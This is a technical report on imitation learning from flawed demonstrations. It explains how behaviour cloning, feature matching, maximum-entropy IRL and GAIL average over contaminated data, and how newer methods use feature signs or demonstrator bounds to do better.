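# Failed and adversarial demonstrations in imitation learning

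## Learning from demonstrations, and the ways a demonstration can be wrong

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a program to do a task, such as steering a car, moving a robot arm or playing a game, from recorded examples of someone doing it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) explains that these methods are attractive because people who know how to do a task can usually demonstrate it even when they could not program it. One of the earliest successes was ALVINN, a driving system from Carnegie Mellon University. It drove across North America using a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units, which had learned to turn camera images into driving commands.

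Each recorded run of the task is a *demonstration*. Imitation learning methods copy what the demonstrations contain, including mistakes. Operators differ in skill, scripted controllers sometimes fail, and automatic checks mark some failed runs as successful, as Bedi (2026) notes in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*. The harm depends on the type of mistake and on how the learning method treats it.

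### States, actions, policies and returns

A simple tea-making task for a robot has three *states*: an empty cup, a cup with a tea bag, and a cup with a tea bag and hot water. In each state the robot chooses an *action*: add the bag, pour the water or serve the cup. Serving ends the run. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A careful policy adds the bag, pours and then serves, each with probability 1. A forgetful policy does the same, except that half the time it serves the cup without adding water.

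To rank the two policies, we need a *reward*, a number assigned to each action in each state. Let it be 1 for serving a cup with both bag and water, and 0 for everything else. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, after multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the careful policy serves two steps after the start, so its return is 0.9² = 0.81. The forgetful policy gets the same return half the time and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is 0.405. In imitation learning, the learner has only the recorded runs and never receives these rewards.

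The *occupancy measure*, ρ, gives how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with the same discount on later steps. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define it as

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

This is the probability of choosing action a in state s, multiplied by the discounted sum over time steps t of the probability that the policy is in s at step t. The values for the two tea-makers are as follows.

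| State | Action | ρ, careful policy | ρ, forgetful policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty cup | Add tea bag | 1 | 1 |
| Cup with tea bag | Pour water | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Cup with tea bag | Serve | 0 | 0.45 |
| Cup with tea bag and water | Serve | 0.81 | 0.405 |

The expected return is the sum of each entry multiplied by its reward. Only the last row has a reward here, so the returns are again 0.81 and 0.405. Dividing an entry by the total for its state recovers the policy. For the cup with only a bag in it, this gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45) = 1/2. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that reproduces ρ also reproduces the policy, including the dry cups it produces.

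### Three ways to learn from demonstrations

*Behaviour cloning* treats imitation as supervised learning, fitting a function from recorded states to the demonstrator's actions. It suits real robots because it needs no simulator or model of the environment. Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023) describe a known weakness in *A Survey of Imitation Learning*. A small error takes the policy into a state that no demonstration covers, and errors then accumulate. Behaviour cloning also gives every recorded state the same weight. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *Where Small Mistakes Matter* that some states matter far more than others. When a robot stacks cubes, it can correct a slip during the reach, but a slip of the same size just before the grasp can lose the cube.

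*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is best, then trains a policy to maximise that reward by trial and error (reinforcement learning). It assumes that the expert acts optimally. Even with a perfect expert, the inference is ambiguous because infinitely many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. IRL also takes a lot of computation, since many versions repeat the reinforcement learning each time the reward estimate changes. However, a policy that has practised in the environment copes better with states outside the demonstrations.

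*Adversarial imitation* trains a policy without an explicit reward function. The standard example is GAIL, from Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. The policy acts in the environment and produces state-action pairs. A classifier called the *discriminator* learns to distinguish these pairs from the demonstrated ones, and its output serves as the policy's training signal. Training alternates between the policy and the discriminator until the discriminator can no longer tell the pairs apart. The policy's occupancy measure then matches that of the demonstrations. In Ho and Ermon's simulated physics tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. The experts were policies already trained on the true objective, so the tests provide little evidence about how GAIL behaves when the data are poor.

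### Five kinds of bad demonstration

A *bad demonstration* is any run whose behaviour the learner should not copy. The term covers at least five kinds of run, which need different remedies.

In a *noisy* demonstration, the demonstrator does the right thing imprecisely. For example, their arm may tremble as they reach for the kettle, but they still make the tea correctly. The errors scatter around the correct action. Bedi points out that behaviour cloning averages over its demonstrations, so these errors tend to cancel out as more demonstrations are added.

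A *suboptimal* demonstration completes the task inefficiently. A demonstrator making a hot drink might hesitate, go round the sugar bowl twice, or put the kettle down only to pick it up again. Such runs are common in teleoperation, where a person steers the robot remotely while the system records. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes novice operators whose runs complete the task but include repeated corrections, stalls and movements close to the limits of the robot's joints. These runs all pass a success check, but *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports that trained policies kept about 90 per cent of the extra path length in such demonstrations.

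In a *failed* demonstration, the demonstrator tries to do a task and does not succeed, for example by spilling the tea they were trying to make. This is probably the easiest kind of wrong demonstration to recognise, because the outcome is visibly wrong and the demonstrator usually knows it.

A *structurally wrong* demonstration violates the definition of the task. In *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, Hussein, Crowe and colleagues give the example of a tea-making run in which the demonstrator never adds the water or the tea bag. The movements can still be quick and smooth, the run ends with a cup on the table, and the demonstrator may believe that it went well. A learner has to distinguish such errors from valid variations, such as putting the milk in first.

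A *planted* demonstration is one that somebody added or altered to make the trained policy misbehave. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) considers an attacker who secretly changes some of the demonstrations and does not reveal the motive. A planted demonstration may be crude, or it may show someone making tea expertly with one step changed.

These kinds overlap, and researchers classify them differently. Bedi counts a run in which the gripper opens halfway and drops the object as a "structural error". If a person had done that while trying to carry the object, the run would be a failed demonstration in the sense used here. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (2021), an earlier workshop version of the tea paper by Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, uses a still broader category that includes any demonstration that departs from the optimal policy or policies as the task expert defines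 them. Read literally, this definition also includes the slow cup.

Planted demonstrations also differ from the other kinds in that only intent defines them. A dry cup from a sleepy demonstrator and a dry cup from a saboteur can be identical as data. Intent still affects what one should expect of the rest of the set, because a saboteur can place bad demonstrations where they do the most damage and design them to pass the filter meant to catch them, while accidental ones are not chosen for either purpose.

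### Why competent people produce them

Fatigue is the most obvious cause of faulty demonstrations, and teleoperation equipment tires operators quickly. In the Maniformer device tests, operators wearing virtual-reality headsets worked for an average of 19 minutes before reporting discomfort, compared with 62 minutes with an ordinary screen. The gap is large, though each average comes from at most nine sessions.

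People's attention lapses even when they aren't tired. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) mentions that professional basketball teams lose the ball 14.3 times per game on average. A program that learned basketball from recordings of the world's best players would therefore be trained on many mistakes.

The control system can also make a skilled person look clumsy. If the video lags behind the robot, the operator notices an overshoot late, stops, waits for the picture to catch up and reverses, and all of this goes into the recording. Maniformer measured the slowdown in simulation by adding delay to the controls while operators tried to reach a 2 cm target. They needed about 13 seconds with no added delay, 26 with an extra 200 milliseconds and about 62 with an extra 800.

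Teachers may also give poor demonstrations because they don't know how the robot learns, a problem that is easy to overlook when they are good at the task. Someone who makes perfect tea may show the robot the same cup in the same spot twenty times, and never show it what to do when the cup is elsewhere. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, attribute much poor teaching to the gap between what the teacher thinks the robot has learned and what it has actually learned. In their two experiments, with 30 and 36 participants, feedback and guidance designed around that gap raised teaching efficiency by roughly 169 to 180 per cent over unguided teaching. Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, trained novices to teach simple motor skills. The novices' teaching, measured by how accurately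 the robot then performed, improved by 79 per cent on average, and by 64 per cent for new skills that the training had not covered. The improvement on new skills suggests that the novices had learned something about teaching beyond the movements they practised.

A recording can be faulty even when the demonstrator did everything right. A clock error can pair each state with an action from several frames later. A joint sensor with the wrong zero point records the same numbers for a different posture. More subtly, a recording can leave out the reason for an action. In Maniformer, an operator who could see a block directly picked it up with the nearer hand, but the block was outside the view of the robot's camera. Policies trained on these runs chose the correct arm half the time, no better than chance. When the operators instead had the robot lean over and look before they chose a hand, the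 trained policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. The first set of runs fits none of the five kinds very well, because the behaviour was correct but the record of it did not contain enough information to learn from.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

"Adversarial" describes the training procedure in "generative adversarial imitation learning", where the policy and the discriminator, both parts of the learner, have opposed objectives. In "adversarial demonstration" it describes the data, and need not involve an adversary. Hussein and colleagues use the term for mistakes that well-meaning experts make because they are tired or don't know enough about robots, while Dasgupta uses it for deliberate sabotage. This report calls the first kind "structurally wrong" and the second "planted".

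The usage varies even within a single paper. Hussein and colleagues motivate their method with the example of the forgotten tea bag, but in their simulated tests they create bad runs by swapping each action in an expert's runs for the opposite one. This corrupts much more of the demonstration than a single omission does, and a method that detects one kind of error may not detect the other.

Training a policy against a discriminator, as GAIL does, gives no protection against bad demonstrations of any kind. The discriminator is trained only to separate the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations, with no separate measure of good tea. If a fifth of the recorded runs end in a dry cup, a policy that always pours the water is distinguishable from the data, and the training signal pushes it towards serving a dry cup in a fifth of its own runs. Wu and colleagues name this as a weakness of GAIL,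 since a policy learned from suboptimal demonstrations will also be suboptimal.

### How much of the data is bad

The *contamination fraction*, ε, is the share of the demonstration data that is bad. In the strict definition given by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, an adversary picks any fraction ε, below one half, of N state-action pairs from a good expert and replaces them with arbitrary values. The adversary represents the worst case, so the definition covers broken sensors and tired operators as well as attacks. Wu and colleagues use a milder model in which nobody chooses which pairs are bad. The data are a random mixture of pairs from an optimal policy and pairs from worse policies, and ε is the weight on the worse ones.

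Both definitions count state-action pairs. Counting runs instead can give a very different figure, because a demonstration can be bad in a few steps and good in the rest. Dasgupta therefore uses two numbers, the fraction of runs that an attacker has modified and the fraction of steps modified within each of those runs. Suppose a set has ten tea-making runs of 50 steps each, and two of them each go wrong for the five steps in which the water should have been added. The contamination is 20 per cent counted by runs, but 10 out of 500, or 2 per cent, counted by state-action pairs. To interpret a value of ε, one therefore needs to know whether it counts runs or pairs.

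Deciding which steps are bad can take judgement. Carrying the cup to the table is right if the cup is full but pointless if it is empty, even though the arm moves the same way.

The choice of unit matters in practice. Throwing out the two bad runs also throws out 90 steps that the demonstrator performed correctly, and Dasgupta argues for keeping the usable parts of such runs. But the 2 per cent figure can make the errors sound more harmless than they are. If the five bad steps fall in one of the few states that Ciftci and colleagues call critical, where a small deviation decides whether the task succeeds, they can matter more than many wobbles on the way to the kettle.

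## Where standard methods assume that every demonstration is correct

Standard imitation methods have no variable for the quality of a demonstration. Each method averages some quantity over the recorded data, weights every run or every step equally, and treats the result as an estimate of what the expert does. A failed attempt to make tea therefore counts as much as a successful one. The average appears in a different term in each method.

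### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Given n recorded state-action pairs, it minimises

L(π) = −(1/n) × Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Each term is a penalty that grows as the policy gives the recorded action a lower probability. Suppose ten tea-making runs reach a state where the cup holds only a tea bag, and the demonstrator pours water in eight of them and serves the dry cup in the other two. If p is the policy's probability of pouring, the loss from this state is proportional to −(8 log p + 2 log(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 0.8. A policy that always pours would do very badly, because the penalty for the two dry cups grows without limit as p approaches 1.

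The assumption is easier to see next to a loss that drops it. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, give a version in which each of N runs has its own weight:

L(π) = −(1/N) × Σᵢ wᵢ × Σ log π(a | s), with the inner sum over the steps of run i

Setting every wᵢ to 1 gives ordinary behaviour cloning, apart from a constant factor, so the ordinary method treats all the runs as equally good. It also gives every step equal weight, so a run of 100 steps has twice the influence of a run of 50, and a demonstrator who hesitates counts for more than one who works quickly.

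### Feature matching

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state by a list of *features*, φ(s), which are numbers between 0 and 1. In a driving task, one feature might record whether the car is in the right-hand lane and another whether it has just hit something. They suppose that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of these features, w · φ(s). The return of a policy is then w · μ(π), where

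μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

is the expected discounted total of each feature, called the policy's *feature expectations*. Two policies with the same μ earn the same return whatever the weights are. A learner can therefore do as well as the expert without ever finding out w, provided that it matches the expert's μ. Abbeel and Ng estimate that from m recorded runs:

μ̂ = (1/m) × Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)

The factor 1/m carries the assumption that every demonstration is correct, because it gives them all equal weight. The rest of the algorithm uses the resulting average, μ̂, as its target. It starts with an arbitrary policy and searches for the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the collection, and repeats the search until the margin is small. Some mixture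 of the collected policies will earn nearly the expert's return.

Abbeel and Ng also prove how many runs are enough for this guarantee to hold with high probability. The guarantee is relative to whoever produced the data. More runs make μ̂ a better estimate of what the demonstrators do on average, including their mistakes, but don't move it towards what they should have done.

Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment shows how closely their method copies a demonstrator. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The inferred reward gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234 for the nasty one. The feature expectation for collisions was 0.117 in the nasty demonstration and 0.133 for the policy trained on it, so the policy crashed slightly more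 than the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng wanted to show that the algorithm could learn any style, and it did. But nothing in the data indicated whether the driver wanted the car to hit others or was trying to drive normally and doing it very badly.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many different policies can have the same feature expectations, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose among them. They take the least committed distribution over behaviour that still matches the features. When actions have predictable results, this gives each whole path ζ the probability

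P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

Here f_ζ is the total of each feature along the path, θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

The method fits θ by making the demonstrated paths as likely as possible. The gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust θ, is

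f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ, where f̃ = (1/m) × Σᵢ f_ζᵢ

Fitting stops when the gradient reaches zero, which happens when the model's expected features equal f̃. f̃ is again an average that weights every demonstration equally.

Ziebart and colleagues used the method on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips. They first discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They therefore used a good deal of judgement about which demonstrations to trust, but only before averaging the remaining trips with equal weight.

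The assumption was also fairly harmless for their purpose. They wanted to predict the routes that drivers take, so the model should predict a driver's habitual detour even if the detour is pointless. The model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that always chose the fastest route. The assumption becomes a problem when somebody uses the same kind of model to decide how a machine should behave.

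### GAIL

Ho and Ermon start from an IRL objective, written with a cost c in place of a reward, so that lower is better:

maximise over c: [ minimum over π of ( −H(π) + E_π[c] ) ] − E_πE[c]

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are, and πE is the expert's policy. The part in square brackets is the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, with a bonus for randomness. Maximising the expression means looking for a cost function under which the expert does much better than the alternatives. The last term, the expert's expected cost, relies on the assumption that every demonstration is correct, because πE is unknown and Ho and Ermon estimate the term from the recorded runs.

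They then show that running reinforcement learning on the inferred cost produces a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure when nothing restricts or penalises the choice of cost function. If the learner visits a state-action pair more often than the expert does, raising that pair's cost increases the objective, and if it visits less often, lowering the cost does. The costs settle only when the two frequencies agree for every pair. IRL of this kind can therefore raise an action's cost enough to bring the learner's use of it down to the frequency in the data, but not below it.

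Exact matching is no use with limited data, because the demonstrations miss most of the pairs in a large environment and the learner would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon therefore add a penalty on cost functions. Their penalty is small when the demonstrated pairs have strongly negative costs, and large when those costs are close to zero, the upper limit. It is itself an average over the demonstrations, so a cost function that treated a demonstrated dry cup as a mistake would incur a larger penalty for doing so. With this choice the whole problem becomes

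minimise over π: D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π)

where λ sets how much randomness is worth. D_JS is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, a measure of how different two distributions are:

D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) = KL(ρ_π ‖ M) + KL(ρ_E ‖ M), with M = (ρ_π + ρ_E)/2

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions, and the sum is zero only when ρ_π and ρ_E are the same. Up to a constant, D_JS is also the best score that a classifier can reach when it tries to separate the learner's pairs from the expert's:

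maximum over D of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))]

This is the discriminator. A value of D near 1 marks a pair as the learner's, and a value near 0 marks it as the expert's. Training collects new runs from the current policy and then alternates two steps:

1. Adjust the discriminator to raise log D on the learner's pairs and log(1 − D) on the demonstrated pairs.
2. Adjust the policy by reinforcement learning, with log D as the cost, and limit the size of the change so that a noisy estimate cannot throw the policy off course.

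The first step labels pairs "expert" based only on whether they came from the demonstration file, so a pair gets that label even if it records a tired person serving a cup with no water in it.

For any state-action pair, the best possible discriminator outputs D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E). In the earlier example, the learner always pours, a fifth of the demonstrated runs end in a dry cup, and γ = 0.9. Pouring has an occupancy of 0.9 for the learner and 0.72 in the data, so D = 0.56 and the cost is log 0.56, or about −0.59. Serving the dry cup has an occupancy of 0 for the learner and 0.18 in the data, so D = 0 and the cost is, in theory, minus infinity. Training stops favoring dry cups only when the learner matches the data, at which point D is one half everywhere.

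### What exactly the assumption is

| Method | What it averages over the demonstrations | What gets equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | −log π(a \| s) | Each step |
| Feature matching | Discounted feature totals | Each run |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Feature totals along the path | Each run |
| GAIL | log(1 − D(s, a)) | Each step, with later steps discounted in the theory |

All four methods average some quantity over the recorded data to estimate what it would be under a policy worth copying. This is valid only if the samples come from the behaviour the learner is trying to estimate and that behaviour is worth copying.

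Researchers often say that standard methods assume optimal demonstrations, which is stronger than assuming correct ones. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) says that most imitation algorithms assume that the optimal policy generated all the demonstrations, and discusses behaviour cloning and GAIL as examples. The mathematics doesn't require optimal demonstrations. Ho and Ermon's matching result holds for any πE, good or bad, and Abbeel and Ng say that their expert is trying to optimise a reward "without necessarily succeeding". GAIL is only meant to match the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator is slow but correct, it should produce a slow but correct policy.

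GAIL does not need optimal demonstrators, but it does need every sample to come from behaviour worth copying. Its target is the average of the whole dataset, so it cannot single out the good demonstrations in a mixed one. Hussein and colleagues criticised the assumption that every demonstration is correct in 2021, when they proposed R-MaxEnt, a form of behaviour cloning that learns a weight for each demonstration.

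Standard methods don't quite need every demonstration to be correct, since the scattered errors of noisy demonstrations tend to cancel out. Feature matching also ignores anything that the features don't record. If no feature records whether the cup contains water, demonstrations that leave it dry don't distort μ̂, but the learner also has no reason to add water.

Osa and colleagues note that many imitation methods also implicitly assume a single expert. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes how GAIL can fail when demonstrations contain several strategies, by learning a blend that resembles none of them. For example, if half of a group of tea-makers add the milk first and half add it last, the learned policy may be poor even though no demonstration is bad.

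### Random slips and consistent errors

Ziebart and colleagues list noisy and imperfect behaviour as a key concern, and say that maximum entropy provides a principled way to handle it. This is true of one sort of imperfection. The reason is clearest in Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced in 2007. Their method infers a probability for each possible reward function R, starting from this model of the expert:

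P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a, R)) / Z

Q* is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and α is our confidence in the expert. *LESS is More* (2020) calls this kind of model *Boltzmann rationality* and describes it as very popular in robotics. Maximum-entropy IRL applies it to whole paths and Bayesian IRL to single actions. In both, a worse choice is exponentially less likely but never impossible, so one mistake cannot rule out the correct reward.

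Suppose tea-making has two candidate rewards. Under the first, pouring water is better than serving the dry cup by 1 unit of Q*, and under the second it is worse by 1 unit. With α = 2, the first reward gives pouring a probability of 0.88 and the second gives it 0.12. Each observed pour therefore favours the first reward by a factor of e², about 7.4, and each dry cup favours the second by the same factor. Eight pours and two dry cups leave the first reward ahead by e¹², or roughly 163,000 to 1, so the two slips hardly affect which reward is inferred.

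If a demonstrator believes that tea is made without water and serves ten dry cups, the odds favor the second reward by e²⁰ to 1, or about 485 million to 1. The model treats each step as independent evidence about the reward, so it counts one misunderstanding ten times. More demonstrations from this person only increase these odds.

Errors can also do harm when most demonstrations are correct. Suppose maximum-entropy IRL has a single feature for water, and two runs in ten leave the water out. The fitted weight on water is then log(8/2), or 1.39. The sign is right, so a policy that fully optimises this reward will always pour, but one that follows the fitted probabilities will still serve a fifth of its cups dry. If a dry cup is a disaster, the weight is also too small. The model cannot represent a mistake that is both serious and frequent, so a frequent mistake gets a small penalty. If the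 reward also has a feature for speed, a weight of 1.39 may not be enough to make pouring the water worthwhile.

Ramachandran and Amir tested Bayesian IRL on two kinds of simulated agent. One stopped learning shortly before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned slightly fewer steps ahead than the task required. In both cases Bayesian IRL came closer to the true reward than an earlier algorithm did. The second agent's error was systematic, so the method can evidently handle a mild, consistent error. However, their model requires the expert to be trying to maximise the true reward. A saboteur maximises a different reward, and Bayesian IRL may recover that one quite accurately.

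### Why researchers made the assumption

People turn to imitation learning when they cannot write down a reward function. Abbeel and Ng give the example of motorway driving, where a driver must weigh speed, following distance, lane choice, pedestrians and much else. Both could drive competently, but they did not think they could specify a reward function for "driving well". They believed this difficulty was a significant barrier to using reinforcement learning, based on their work on robots and their conversations with engineers in industry.

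In this setting the demonstrations are the only definition of the task, so the learner has no standard by which to judge one of them wrong. Abbeel and Ng had the same difficulty when evaluating their driving experiment. They had never specified a true reward, so they could not score the learned policies and had to compare them with the demonstrations instead.

When a method assumes that every demonstration is correct, weighting them equally is reasonable because any other weights would need a justification from outside the data. Many rewards already fit any set of demonstrations, and letting the learner disregard some of them would allow even more. Guarantees that the learner will approach the expert's performance also depend on this assumption, since they require the data to come from the expert.

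To do better than the average of the file, then, a method needs some further piece of information.

### Knowing which features are good

One candidate is whether each feature is good or bad. A person who cannot say how to weigh speed against safety may still be sure that collisions are bad. Also in 2007, Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* showed how to use this knowledge. They objected that feature matching guarantees that the learner does almost as well as the expert, but also "almost as badly".

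They define every feature so that more of it is better, and then let the learner play a game against an opponent who chooses the weights:

maximise over π, minimise over w: w · μ(π) − w · μ_E

The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. The opponent's best reply is to put all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead over the expert is smallest, so the learner maximises its smallest lead. This smallest lead is never negative at the solution. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, the learner will beat the expert whatever the true weights are.

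Syed and Schapire tried this in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions. The other drove slowly and deliberately hit cars and left the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game-theoretic method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
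| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game-theoretic method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game-theoretic method, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching reproduced both drivers, and the game-theoretic method improved on both. The last two rows are identical, which suggests that the bad demonstrations contributed nothing and that the good driving came entirely from the signs of the features. With the fast demonstrator, the learner kept the speed and roughly halved the collisions. Avoiding all of them would have meant slowing down, and so doing worse than the demonstrator on speed.

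If the sign of a feature is unknown, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. But if the list includes the negative of every feature, any departure from the expert does worse on some feature or its negative, so the best possible lead is zero and the method goes back to copying. The exception therefore applies only to the extent that someone can name the relevant features and give their signs, which is hard in complicated tasks. When Ho and Ermon tested a later method with the same kind of cost function on a simulated four-legged robot, it did worse than choosing actions at random.

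### Learning a reward when no demonstrator is optimal

A limit on how bad each demonstrator can be is another useful piece of information. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask what one can infer from several imperfect demonstrators whose limits are known. For each demonstrator k they take a declared bound bₖ and keep only the rewards r that satisfy

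(best return possible under r) − (return of demonstrator k under r) ≤ bₖ

The rewards that pass this test for every demonstrator form the *feasible reward set*. In small environments the conditions are linear, so standard optimisation software can handle them.

Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove two results about how closely the set matches the rewards under which the truly optimal policy is best. In the first, the match is good if some blend of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a tight bound. The second holds even if all the demonstrators are poor, as long as every seriously wrong reward is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's bound. Demonstrators who are each competent at a different part of the task can meet this condition together.

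They tested the second case on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew the right action at one portal and otherwise behaved as if portals did not exist. The score measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward, so 0 is perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the feasible-set method's score fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the score for maximum-entropy IRL barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

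The difference comes from averaging. With 20 demonstrators, 19 ignore any given portal, so a method that fits the pooled data treats ignoring it as the expert's choice. Kim and colleagues note that fitting by likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, good or not. In the feasible-set method, each demonstrator imposes a separate condition, so the other 19 do not outweigh the one who knows about the portal. The method's advantage did not come from information about which demonstrators were better, since every demonstrator in the test had the same bound.

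A second test used a small language model and arithmetic problems that required five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made wrong calls to the other four. The test measured how often the learned model ranked the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one. The feasible-set method's score rose from 63.7 per cent with one demonstrator to 75.2 per cent with five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent that a constant reward would get.

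The method still has to choose one reward from the set, which always includes useless ones such as a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal. Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the demonstrators' average performance most exceeds that of a baseline policy known to be much worse. They weight the demonstrators equally, as in the earlier average, but use this average only to choose among rewards that satisfy every bound.

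The bounds are the weak point. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that bounds may be unavailable in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching validation performance. This requires a way to measure performance, which people doing imitation learning often lack. A bound that is too loose excludes very little, while one that is too tight can exclude the true reward. A single bad demonstrator with an overoptimistic bound is enough to exclude the true reward, because the other demonstrators can't override that bound.

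## What bad demonstrations do to the learned policy

A learner that perfectly matches a contaminated dataset behaves like a mixture of the good and bad demonstrators and earns the average of their returns, weighted by their shares of the data. This makes the damage from a given share of bad data easy to calculate. Real learners match the data imperfectly and can do better or worse than this average.

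### Why the average of two demonstrators is a real policy

Suppose that a share 1 − ε of the runs comes from a good demonstrator with policy π_G and occupancy measure ρ_G, and the remaining share ε comes from a bad one with policy π_B and measure ρ_B. The pooled data then have the measure

ρ_mix(s, a) = (1 − ε) ρ_G(s, a) + ε ρ_B(s, a)

A learner can match this average only if a single policy produces it. That needs proof, because the average of two valid things can be invalid, just as the average of two routes around a lake can run through the water.

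Ho and Ermon give the test for a valid occupancy measure. No entry may be negative, and every state s must satisfy

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ × Σ P(s | s′, a) ρ(s′, a), with the second sum over all s′ and a

Here p₀(s) is the probability that a run starts in s, and P(s | s′, a) is the probability that action a in state s′ leads to s. The left side is how often the policy is in s. The right side adds how often it starts there to how often it arrives from another state.

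Both demonstrators' measures pass this test, and so does their weighted average, ρ_mix. To see why, we can multiply the good demonstrator's equation by 1 − ε and the bad one's by ε, then add them. The two p₀ terms combine into p₀ because the weights add up to 1, and every other term becomes the matching term for ρ_mix. The set of measures that pass is therefore *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The addition works only if p₀ and P are the same in both equations, so the demonstrators must share their start states and the dynamics of the environment.

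One could produce the same average by tossing a weighted coin before each run and then copying either the good or the bad demonstrator until the run ends. The proof gives something less obvious, which is that a policy with no memory of any coin toss can produce the same visit frequencies. Dividing ρ_mix by its total for each state recovers that policy:

π_mix(a | s) = [(1 − ε) ρ_G(s) π_G(a | s) + ε ρ_B(s) π_B(a | s)] / [(1 − ε) ρ_G(s) + ε ρ_B(s)]

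where ρ(s) is the sum of ρ(s, a) over actions. This is the *mixture policy*. Its weights depend on how often each demonstrator visits the state, so they change from place to place. Suppose ε is 0.2, and the good demonstrator crosses a patch of loose rock in one run out of ten while the bad one crosses it in every run. The weights there are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the good demonstrator and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the bad one. On the rock, the mixture policy follows the bad demonstrator 71 per cent of the time, even though most of the data is good.

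*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) uses the mixture policy to show that methods like GAIL are not robust to bad data. The printed formula mistakenly weights the two policies by ρ(s, a) instead of ρ(s). If the good demonstrator always goes left at some state and the bad one always goes right, the printed formula gives both actions a probability of 1. This error does not affect the paper's conclusion that exact matching recovers the expert only when all the data come from the expert.

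At the mixture policy, the divergence between the learner and the data is zero. The best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, and its score is −2 log 2, or about −1.39, when both measures are scaled to add up to 1. The score is the same when a learner perfectly matches flawless data. The training curves therefore don't show whether the data contains bad demonstrations, and a lower loss only means that the learner copies the mixture more closely.

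The return of a policy is a sum over the entries of its occupancy measure, so it averages in the same way:

return(π_mix) = (1 − ε) × return(π_G) + ε × return(π_B)

The learner's return falls short of the good demonstrator's by ε, the share of bad runs, times the gap between the good and bad demonstrators' returns. A small share of disastrous runs can therefore reduce the learner's return more than a large share of slow ones.

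Behaviour cloning reaches the same policy if it can fit each state separately, because the action frequencies that it copies approach the mixture policy as the data grow. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, bound the expected shortfall from the expert, up to a constant factor, by

ε × (return of the expert − return of the other demonstrator) + |S| H² log N / N

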